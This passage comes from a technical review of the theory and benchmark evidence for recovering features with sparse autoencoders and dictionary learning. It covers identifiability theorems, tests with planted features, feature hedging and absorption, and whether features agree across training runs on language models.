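Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that far fewer inputs are enough when D is square and invertible, meaning that there are as many features as dimensions and their directions are linearly independent. Each feature's value is then exactly some weighted sum of the activation's entries. If every feature is active in 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, a sum that gives one feature is non-zero in 10 per cent of inputs, while a sum that mixes two is non-zero in about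 19 per cent. The sparsest sums therefore give the individual features. If two features always occur together, their mixture is also non-zero in only 10 per cent of inputs, so this test can't separate them.

With d dimensions, about d log d inputs determine the dictionary with high probability. For 512 dimensions, that is about 3,200 inputs, ignoring constants. Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm and prove that it works with up to about √d active features per input, or 23 here. Their proof requires about d² log² d inputs, or ten million.

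The argument fails in superposition because, with more features than dimensions, generally no weighting isolates one feature. The three directions 120 degrees apart are an example.

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) allows both superposition and noise. They study the same kind of loss as the basic SAE uses, but infer the codes separately for each input. They prove that, with enough data, this loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary. An algorithm that starts close enough can converge to that minimum, but the theorem doesn't show that a random start will lead there, or that no other dictionary has a lower loss.

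The theorem's conditions are strict. Every set of k features must be equally likely, and the overlaps between any one direction and any k others must add up to at most 0.25. A million directions spread as evenly as possible in 4,096 dimensions would meet the overlap condition for at most 16 active features. The number of inputs needed grows as dm³ for m features in d dimensions, or about 4 × 10²¹ here, ignoring constants. Another condition, which limits the number of features, has such large constants that it rules out this dictionary even with one active feature. Gribonval and colleagues think this limit is probably an artefact of their proof.

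The theorem also assumes that the signs of the active features are uncorrelated. In an SAE every active feature has a positive strength, so the theorem doesn't cover its codes when two or more features are active. But the theorem still holds if some activations are not sparse sums at all, provided their total energy is small. This is useful for networks, where some of the structure may not consist of single directions.

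Other algorithms have guarantees that don't require a good starting point. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) describes one that roughly estimates the dictionary by clustering the data. It then finds each code by minimising the absolute sum, keeps only the signs of the strengths, and uses them to recalculate the directions. For this kind of method, Gribonval and colleagues list a limit on active features that grows no faster than the fifth root of the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, that is about five features for 4,096 dimensions.

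### Blind microscopy as dictionary learning

Blind structured illumination can also be written as dictionary learning. Multiplying the light pattern I by the sample ρ point by point is the same as multiplying I by a diagonal matrix of the sample's densities, so without noise

y = H(I × ρ) = H · diag(ρ) · I

This has the form y = Dz, with D = H · diag(ρ) and the light pattern as the code z. Earlier, the code was the product of light and sample, but here the sample is part of the dictionary because, like H, it stays the same in every measurement.

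Each column of this dictionary is the blurred image of a single point, multiplied by the density at that point. The microscopist knows the blur, so they know the direction of every column and have to find only the lengths. In a network, the directions are unknown, and the lengths can be set by convention.

Dictionary learning can leave the scale of each direction undetermined without harm, but in microscopy that scale is the density at each point, which is what we want to measure. If the density at one point doubled and the light there halved in every pattern, the pictures would not change. A theorem that recovers a dictionary only "up to scale" therefore gives no information about the sample's density. To fix the scale, blind-SIM needs a separate assumption that the light, averaged over the patterns, is even across the sample.

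The dictionary also has many more unknowns for a network than for a microscope image. For an image of 80 by 80 pixels, D has about 41 million entries, but they depend on only 6,400 unknown densities. A network with 512-entry activations and 1,024 features has 523,264 unknowns in its dictionary, even after we fix the length of every column.

### Why covariance is not enough for a free dictionary

In microscopy, the covariance of the pictures can determine the sample beyond the lens's cutoff without any sparsity. We might hope that the covariance of the activations would determine D in the same way. Suppose the feature strengths are uncorrelated and all have variance σ². The covariance of the activations is then

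σ²DDᵀ

Now replace D with DQ, where Q is any rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The new covariance is

σ²(DQ)(DQ)ᵀ = σ²DQQᵀDᵀ = σ²DDᵀ

The covariance is therefore the same for D and DQ. For example, the three directions 120 degrees apart give a DDᵀ of 1.5 times the identity matrix. Turning all three by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), which have the same DDᵀ. The columns still have length 1, so fixing their lengths doesn't remove the ambiguity.

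Knowing the covariance C of the codes wouldn't remove the ambiguity either, because replacing D with DC^½QC^−½, for any orthogonal Q, leaves the covariance of the activations unchanged.

A rotation usually can't turn one microscope dictionary into another, because the result has to keep the form H · diag(ρ). In the simplest case, H is invertible and the light varies independently at every point with variance 1. The covariance is then H · diag(ρ²) · H. Undoing the blur gives ρ² at each point, which determines ρ because densities can't be negative.

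A real lens isn't invertible, which makes the case of independent light less favourable. Idier and colleagues show that the covariance then determines frequencies of ρ² up to twice the lens's cutoff, but this doesn't guarantee any finer detail in ρ itself. Their positive result requires light that is correlated between neighbouring points.

The network's covariance matrix also has too few entries to determine the dictionary. For 512-entry activations, it has 131,328 distinct entries, which leaves at least 391,936 of the dictionary's 523,264 unknowns undetermined. For the 80-by-80 image, the covariance matrix has about 20 million distinct entries for only 6,400 unknowns, although the blur makes many of them redundant.

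Sparsity can determine the rotation because most rotations make sparse codes less sparse. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two active features instead of one. This difference doesn't show up in the covariance. If the strengths had a joint normal distribution, with no exact zeros, the mean and covariance would describe the data completely, and no number of activations could determine D. Learning a free dictionary therefore requires sparsity or some other departure from a normal distribution.

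### Correct directions with incorrect codes

An SAE learns its encoder together with its dictionary, so theorems about per-input inference don't apply to it directly. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE with encoder ReLU(Dᵀy), no offsets and no sparsity penalty. In their model, each feature is independently zero with probability S and positive otherwise. The feature directions form pairs or polygons like those in the toy models of superposition, so no two directions have a positive inner product. Cui, Zhang and colleagues derive a closed-form solution in which the SAE's directions are the true feature directions.

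The codes can still be wrong when several features are active, as two of their examples show. In the first, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), from which the SAE computes strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature's strength is 80 per cent too low, the third feature is missing, and the first wrongly appears to be the strongest.

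In the second example, the directions are 120 degrees apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

These errors have different causes. In the first example, the second and third features largely cancel, so no method could recover their strengths from that activation alone. In the second example, minimising the sum of non-negative strengths would give 0.4, 0.2 and 0. This is still wrong, but it fits the activation exactly and finds two of the three features, so part of the error comes from the one-pass encoder.

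Neither error can happen when only one feature is active. Cui and colleagues therefore prove full recovery in the limit where S approaches 1 and two features are almost never active together.

They also state that the solution is unique in this limit when the SAE has exactly as many columns as there are features, but there are exceptions. Suppose four features have the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An SAE with all four directions turned by 45 degrees also reconstructs every activation perfectly, so without a sparsity penalty the loss is zero for both dictionaries. The turned dictionary represents (1, 0) with two features of strength 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The true dictionary needs a total strength of only 1, so a penalty on absolute strengths would favour it.

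The assumption about inner products also limits the number of features. In d dimensions, at most 2d non-zero directions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, so the limit for a width of 4,096 is 8,192 features. A model of that width with a million features would be well outside the theory.

Cui and colleagues propose a weighted loss to reduce the errors in the codes. The ordinary loss doesn't measure these errors well. In the first example it is zero, although the squared error in the code is 1.28. The weighted loss gives less weight to dimensions that mix many features, using variance to identify them roughly. In simulations, this brought the codes closer to the true ones when many features were active. It can't help in the first example, because a reconstruction error of zero is still zero after weighting.

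They also tested the method on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using an automatic interpretability score. To compute the score, one language model describes the texts that activate a feature, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The weighted loss raised the score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9 points. This is evidence that the features became easier to describe, but as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that is easy to describe may not be one the network uses.

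### A guarantee for features that rarely occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a more optimistic result under different assumptions. In their model, the number of features active at once stays below a fixed limit as the total number grows, and features are reasonably strong on average when active. The feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Features also rarely occur together. For m features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√m.

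With a million features, that means far less than one input in a thousand. If "Christmas" and "December" are separate features, "December" would have to be active in only a tiny fraction of the inputs that activate "Christmas". Ordinary language is unlikely to meet this condition for every pair of features.

If the conditions hold, the data determine the directions approximately, and we don't need to know the number of features in advance. Another dictionary that meets the same conditions may split one feature among several columns, but combining those columns gives back the original direction. Unlike Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this one doesn't require every possible set of features to occur.

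A second theorem concerns training. Chen and colleagues give each column of the SAE a fixed negative offset, so that it responds to only a small fraction p of the inputs. They assume the true directions are random and all features are about equally common. If the SAE is wide enough, at least one of its columns becomes almost perfectly aligned with each feature after a fixed number of training steps.

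"Wide enough" can mean extremely wide. The required number of columns is roughly

m × (1/p)^{1/h²}

where h measures how strong a feature typically is when the whole code has length 1. For three equally strong active features, 1/h² is 3, so with p = 0.01 the SAE would need a million columns per feature. With 100 equally strong active features, the exponent would be 100.

In the simulations, about three columns per feature were enough. The proof treats the columns as if they learned independently, so many of them can learn the same feature. In ordinary training, once one column has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction error, so the other columns are more likely to learn something else.

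The limit on co-occurrence did matter in the simulations. With 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active at a time, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 1/16. When half the features were less than 0.3 times as common as the others, the single-offset method also recovered noticeably fewer of these rare features. A version that divides the columns into groups, each responding to a different fraction of inputs, still found many of the rare features when they were less than a tenth as common as the others.

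| | Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | Independent of each other; full recovery only when two are almost never active together | Up to a fixed number, but any given pair is rarely active together |
| Directions | No positive inner products | Nearly perpendicular; random in the training theorem |
| Encoder offset | None | Fixed and negative in the training theorem |
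| Result | A solution that minimises the loss | Directions that training reaches |

Whether an encoder needs a negative offset depends on the assumptions about feature directions. If all the inner products between directions are zero or negative, a single active feature can't raise the readings of the others, and ReLU sets those readings to zero. Random directions have positive inner products about half the time, so the encoder needs a negative offset to remove the resulting false activity.

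The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions seem to. Chen and colleagues' training theorem guarantees the correct directions but not the correct strengths in each code. Cui and colleagues' closed-form solution also has the correct directions, and the shrinking and vanishing happen in the codes. One could therefore train an SAE, keep its dictionary, and replace its encoder with per-input inference. This would remove the error caused by the encoder, but not the ambiguity caused by features cancelling.

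### Why activations might be linear in the first place

All these theorems assume that activations have the form y = Dz, with or without noise. Klindt and colleagues propose a three-step argument that starts instead with how the network's inputs are generated. They suppose that hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, produce each image through an unknown nonlinear process.

The first step uses a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which assumes that the hidden variables form clusters corresponding to the classes the network has to recognise. Under this assumption, if a network with a linear final classifier reaches the lowest possible classification loss, its activations are a linear function of the hidden variables. The second step uses sparse coding to recover the variables from the activations. Since the true variables are unknown, the third step tests whether people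 can make sense of the recovered ones.

The theorem in the first step assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, but the second step is needed because there are supposed to be more variables than dimensions. If an invertible matrix maps 4,096 variables to 4,096 activation entries, the dictionary is square and there is no superposition, and the theorem doesn't apply to a million variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also note that the theorem places the hidden variables on a sphere and often treats them as dense, whereas sparse coding requires most of them to be zero. The case for y = Dz in superposition therefore depends on experiments, such as adding the activations for an elephant and a pink ball, rather than on this theorem.

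The third step assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. In one test, people try to find the word that doesn't belong in a list of words associated with the same feature. Klindt and colleagues cite work by Faruqui and colleagues in which accuracy rose from 57 per cent for ordinary word vectors to 71 per cent for sparse codes. But such scores depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

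Recovered directions can also look meaningless even when the codes are right. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed small patches of natural images to half their original number of values. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images.

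## Planted features: sparse autoencoders tested where the right answer is known

Because nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, researchers test SAEs on artificial activations. They choose a dictionary D and, for each input, a sparse code z, then compute the activations y = Dz. They give the SAE only y and compare the features it learns with the ones they planted.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, reported an early test of this kind in its 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its researchers planted twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score the result, they matched each planted direction with the most similar column of the learned dictionary and averaged the cosines of the angles between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and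 0 for perpendicular ones. The SAE recovered almost all the planted directions, even when its dictionary had eight times as many columns as there were features.

The sparsity penalty worked only within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. If the penalty was too weak, an SAE could reconstruct the activations well but learn the wrong directions. The researchers could detect this only because they knew the planted features. Their score measured only the directions, so an SAE could score well even if its codes were incorrect.

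### Familiar features in new combinations

Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also scored the codes and tested whether each method still works on combinations of features absent from its training data.

Their analysis of three features in a plane shows why new combinations are difficult. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the other two. In training, feature 1 occurs only with feature 2. A linear probe, which reads a feature as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can then read feature 1 perfectly by ignoring the direction of feature 2. But if feature 1 later occurs with feature 3, the same probe reads

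z₁ − ½z₃

so strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 give a reading of 0.4. Suppose we use this probe to detect when feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. If all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probe misses half of those cases, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent. The activation still determines both strengths, because at most two features are active and none is negative. But no single weighted sum can recover feature 1 alongside both of the others.

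The main experiments have between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions and no noise. Each input usually has ten active features, with strengths between 0 and 1. When there are 100 features, the training inputs that contain feature 1 take their other nine from features 2 to 50. The test inputs instead combine feature 1 with features 51 to 100, which occur in training but never with feature 1.

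To score the codes, Barin Pacela and colleagues calculated the correlation between each learned feature's strength and each planted feature's strength across inputs. They then paired learned and planted features one to one to make the average correlation as high as possible, and used that average as the score. The score doesn't depend on the order or scale of the features, and a score of 1 means that the codes are otherwise correct. They also trained a simple classifier on each method's codes to detect whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5.

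### The methods they compared

| Method | Dictionary | How it finds a code |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input inference with the true dictionary | Given | Optimisation for each activation |
| Classical dictionary learning | Learned by alternating between codes and directions | Optimisation for each activation |
| SAE | Learned together with the encoder | Usually one pass through the encoder |
| SAE dictionary with per-input inference | Taken from a trained SAE | Optimisation for each activation |
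| Linear probe | None | Weighted sums fitted to the true codes |

The per-input method is an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with every strength at zero. In each round, it compares the reconstruction with the activation and adjusts all the strengths at once to reduce the error. It then moves every strength towards zero by a fixed amount, which removes the small ones. The code settles after about 100 rounds.

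The four kinds of SAE differ in how they make the code sparse. The basic version uses ReLU. JumpReLU sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, while TopK keeps only the k largest readings. The fourth uses matching pursuit, which works like orthogonal matching pursuit but doesn't refit the strengths of the directions it has already picked.

Suppose two features have strengths of 1 and 0.8, and their directions overlap by 0.5. Projecting the activation onto both directions gives 1.4 and 1.3, because each value includes part of the other feature. Matching pursuit gives 1.4 and 0.6 because it assigns too much to the first feature, which leaves too little for the second. FISTA adjusts both strengths together and gets slightly less than 1 and 0.8 because of the sparsity penalty.

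### How recovery changes with dimensions, data and features

With the true dictionary, the recovery score rose sharply to nearly 1 once the number of dimensions passed the threshold that compressed sensing predicts, roughly 2k ln(m/k) for m features with k active. It stayed at 0.95 or above for up to 10,000 features. The paper's conclusion reports a lower minimum, 0.83, for the held-out combinations. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the codes if the directions are known.

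The SAEs mostly levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, however many dimensions they had. Their codes gave the classifier no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

Classical dictionary learning did much better when there were few features. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to about 0.98 with 1,000. The classifier was then right on 88 per cent of the held-out combinations, compared with 68 per cent for the linear probe. The ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

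With 10,000 features, classical learning scored only about 0.3. Barin Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main unsolved problem. But they used 5,000 training activations regardless of the number of features, so with 10,000 features and ten active, each feature occurred only about five times. A dictionary that large could also use a separate column for every training activation and reproduce the whole training set with one active feature per input, which is sparser than the true codes. The low score therefore doesn't show how well classical learning would work with enough data, and the test that varied the amount of data had only 100 features.

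The SAE results may also depend on the settings. Training used a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, while per-input inference used 0.1, though the two losses may be scaled differently. In some tests, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 per cent of their features, so their codes were hardly sparse. Conjecture had found that an SAE learns the wrong directions when the penalty is too weak, and its own SAE worked well with a suitable penalty. The scores of 0.2 to 0.5 are therefore poor evidence of what a well-tuned SAE can do.

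### Swapping the encoder

An SAE can produce a wrong code because its dictionary is wrong, its encoder is inaccurate, or both. To separate these causes, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They ran FISTA from two starting points, zero and the SAE's own code.

In most cases the swap made little difference. The SAE's encoder and both versions of FISTA scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical learning, with its own dictionary, scored about 0.75 to 0.95 where it worked. FISTA is nearly perfect when it has the true directions, so its poor scores here suggest errors in the SAE's directions. Correcting the column lengths had no effect.

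With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true directions was about 0.2 to 0.35 for both the SAEs and classical learning. Random directions would do about as well. In 125 dimensions, roughly the number this test would have used, the closest of 5,000 random directions to a given true direction typically has a cosine of about 0.33 with it. Neither method had learned much about the dictionary, as we would expect with so little data.

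TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its learned directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary scored about 0.87 on the held-out combinations. Elsewhere, the paper reports a TopK score of 0.35 to 0.45 with the same number of features. Both scores can be right if the higher one comes from running FISTA on TopK's dictionary and the lower one from TopK's own encoder. That would mean TopK learned a good dictionary and its encoder caused most of the error. The encoder activated the right number of features, but only about half of them were correct.

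It is unclear whether TopK keeps this advantage in larger problems. The main text says the advantage disappears, but an appendix caption says the cosine stays above 0.9 at every size tested.

The paper is also inconsistent about the encoder. Its abstract and conclusion attribute the problem to the dictionary, but an earlier section identifies the encoder as the bottleneck. Another section reports that more data doesn't close the "amortisation gap", the accuracy lost by using a learned encoder instead of per-input inference. These last two sections compare SAEs with methods that have different and better dictionaries, so the comparisons can't show which part of the SAE is at fault.

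The swap is better evidence, and for ReLU and JumpReLU it suggests that the directions are the main problem. The appendix does report some improvement from changing the encoder: with 5,000 features and a better-chosen penalty, FISTA raised one score from about 0.25 to 0.4. The swap also can't show that the original encoders were accurate, because even a perfect inference method would do badly with the wrong directions.

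### What the encoder gets wrong with the right directions

The opposite experiment gives the SAE the true dictionary and trains only its encoder. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) did this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE's encoder, and per-input inference scored highest. The SAE's one-pass encoder therefore loses some accuracy even when the dictionary is correct.

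They also proved that an encoder with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. For example, no single weighted sum can isolate one of the three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are, and a particular set of inputs may avoid the worst cases.

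When O'Neill and colleagues had each method learn the dictionary as well, per-input inference produced codes that scored over 10 per cent higher than the SAE's and directions that were about 10 per cent better. They then trained the methods on activations from GPT-2, a language model, and measured how well another language model could describe the features. Per-input inference and the SAE both had a median score of about 0.6, compared with 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the weak result for per-input inference to poor tuning, so this comparison doesn't settle whether it gives more interpretable features.

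A learned direction can closely match a planted feature even if the encoder never activates it for that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. Two of the 22 recovered features never activated their matching direction in a well-trained SAE, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

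This is partly because the network stored some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions. If we ignore the sign, one column matches both features in a pair. But the encoder gives a positive reading for only one, and ReLU sets the other to zero. Scores based on directions alone, including the one in Conjecture's report, can therefore miss encoder failures.

### How correlated features merge

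Barin Pacela and colleagues chose the active features at random, apart from the held-out combinations. In ordinary text, though, many features tend to occur together or separately. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how these correlations can distort the directions when an SAE has fewer columns than features.

Their simplest case has two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single column. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and with feature 2 in another 10 per cent, always at strength 1. Feature 2 never occurs alone. If the column points along feature 1, (1, 0), the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly but misses feature 2, and the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the column to (0.96, 0.29) makes the reconstruction slightly worse when feature 1 is alone but better when both features are present, and the average error falls to 0.07.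 Training therefore merges some of feature 2 into the column for feature 1.

If two features tend not to occur together, the column picks up a negative amount of the second feature instead. In these small tests, independent features didn't merge, and neither did correlated features when the SAE had a column for each one.

Even an SAE with enough columns merges features if it can activate too few at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 were active at once. An SAE that also activated 11 on average learned the correct directions, but one limited to five mixed several features in every column. Superposition can't have caused the mixing, because the planted directions didn't overlap.

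With only five active features, the incorrect dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. The true dictionary would also look worse than the incorrect one on a plot of reconstruction error against the number of active features, which researchers often use to compare SAEs.

Allowing 18 active features also caused mixing, although many columns remained correct. An SAE that began with 20 active features and gradually reduced the number to 11 still learned the right directions, but one that began with two and increased to 11 never fully recovered. For real activations, where the true number is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the setting at which the learned columns overlap least on average, which gave the correct number in the planted tests.

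### How one feature absorbs another

Giving an SAE more columns reduces merging but can cause a different error called feature absorption, which occurs when one feature is present only if another is. For example, every input that contains the word "short" also contains a word that starts with S.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four perpendicular features and gave the SAE four columns. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present. The SAE still learned a correct column for feature 0, but its encoder did not activate that column when feature 1 was present. The column for feature 1 became a blend of both directions, so it could reconstruct the pair by itself.

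This blend lowers the sparsity penalty. If both features have strength 1, the true dictionary represents the pair with a total strength of 2, while a single column halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation just as well with a strength of 1.41. Per-input inference with the same penalty wouldn't prevent this, because the blended dictionary has a lower loss even when every code is optimal.

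A published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has the same problem. One of its columns appears to detect words that start with S, but it isn't active for "short". A column specific to that word is active instead, and it contains part of the "starts with S" direction. With that part removed, turning the column off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

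Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE represents one broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, a column for words that start with L may split into one for capital L and one for lower-case l. Splitting is not necessarily a problem, because people can identify the parts and combine them. After absorption, a column can look like a reliable detector of words that start with S but miss some of them without any obvious pattern.

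Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation from a small first group of columns alone, and also from successively larger groups. This is meant to prevent absorption, because the first group has to represent general features even when a more specific feature is also present. But that group is effectively a narrow SAE, so it is more likely to merge correlated features, as Chanin and colleagues point out in the hedging paper.

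### A larger test with correlated features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one test, with 16,384 features planted in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with a more general one. If the dictionary were known, about 420 dimensions would be enough to recover the codes, by the formula 2k ln(m/k).

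The F1 score measures how accurately each SAE feature detected its best-matching planted feature, and is high only when there are few false alarms and few misses. The best SAE, a Matryoshka version, scored about 0.88. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs don't capture, although the probes had the advantage of being trained with the correct labels.

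Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the error comes from the SAEs' designs and training, since the features in this test are single directions. But they gave each SAE only 4,096 columns, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs for real language models to be too narrow as well. The SAEs couldn't have represented every feature separately, so this test doesn't show how much of the error would remain with enough columns.

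The SAE with matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but recovered the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same number of features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its directions and codes got worse. They suggest that its more flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations without learning the features. The test didn't include classical dictionary learning, which had done best at learning small dictionaries from independent features.

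## Real activations: do separate training runs find the same features?

A trained language model has no planted dictionary to compare an SAE with, so researchers compare SAEs with each other. They train the same SAE several times on the same activations and change only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. If the activations determine a unique set of features and training finds it, every run should produce the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order of the features.

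### Why agreement is only a minimum test

If two runs reconstruct the activations equally well but use different features, the data and the training method do not determine a single set of features. Someone who had trained only one SAE wouldn't know which of its features depended on the random seed.

Passing the test proves much less, because every run can have the same error. In the earlier example of hedging, every successful run would learn the same blend of two correlated features, so the results would match perfectly. Comparing runs, like comparing repeated images of a cell, measures only how much the estimates vary around their average, which can be wrong.

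Runs may also agree because they started from the same initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

Disagreement between runs can also have more than one explanation. Each run may have learned real features but missed many others. For example, if a layer has 100,000 features and each SAE has room for 32,768, two runs that each learned a random selection of real features would have only about a third of their features in common.

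### How much separate runs agree

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 columns on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired the columns one to one to maximise the average cosine, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two SAEs with about 131,000 columns shared only 30 per cent.

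Agreement rose with longer training and fell when the SAE had more columns or more active features. It was higher for SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. This may be because the penalty can favor one dictionary over another that reconstructs equally well, whereas TopK does not distinguish among codes with the permitted number of active features.

Features found in only one run could still be easy to describe, so a convincing description doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10.

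Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 columns, and counted a feature as present in another run if one of that run's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two results don't contradict each other because Paulo and Belrose used a different model, twice as many columns and a stricter matching rule.

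The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features also referred to spelling more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. In a test with planted features, SAEs recovered the space spanned by a group of features but not the individual features. In GPT-2, the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60 to 65 per cent of the full space. Two unrelated subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance, so overlap between runs would be weak evidence for the argument. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions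 in one run worked almost as well on another, which is better evidence.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if two runs learn identical dictionaries, they can disagree about which features are active. Suppose the dictionary includes these four directions:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89)

The activation (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), and also approximately 1.49 × (0.89, 0.45) + 3.73 × (0.45, 0.89). If one encoder uses the first combination and another uses the second, both reconstruct the activation with two features, but they share no active features.

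*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) turns this construction into a theorem. It constructs a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that uses the ambiguous directions has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features for some inputs. This dictionary is an extreme case, because all its columns lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active features. The theorem proves that a stable dictionary is not enough to guarantee stable codes, but it does not show that SAEs learn dictionaries like this one in practice. A penalty on absolute strengths would also break the tie in the example, because the totals differ (7 and 5.2).

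Restricted isometry would rule out this ambiguity, but in a large dictionary there are far too many groups of features to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore relax the condition and require it only for groups that the data produce. They take the features active in either of two observed inputs and require, for every code w that uses only those features,

(1 − δ)‖w‖² ≤ ‖Dw‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖w‖²

with δ below 1. The four directions above fail this test if one input uses the first pair and another uses the second, because four directions in a plane always have some combination that adds up to zero.

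A second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree. Both must satisfy the relaxed condition, reconstruct every activation accurately, and use the best-fitting strengths for their active features. The features must also occur in varied combinations. The dictionaries and codes then match, apart from order, sign and an error that shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that one assumption was too weak. The corrected assumption requires the strengths of each set of active features to vary enough to fill a region with as many dimensions as the set has features.

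### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues start from a TopK SAE and first allow negative strengths, so the encoder keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values. A signed SAE needs only one column where an ordinary TopK SAE often learns two opposite ones.

The next step adds a penalty on overlaps between features that the encoder is likely to use together. For a group of s features, the penalty equals s − 1 times the average squared overlap between them. Random directions would give about 0.10 for a group of 80 in 768 dimensions. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the signed SAE's value from 0.183 to 0.114. This measure is an average over sampled groups, but the theorem requires a bound that holds for every pair of observed codes.

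The last change replaces the one-pass encoder with five rounds of adjustment:

new code = AbsTopK(S × old code + W(y − b))

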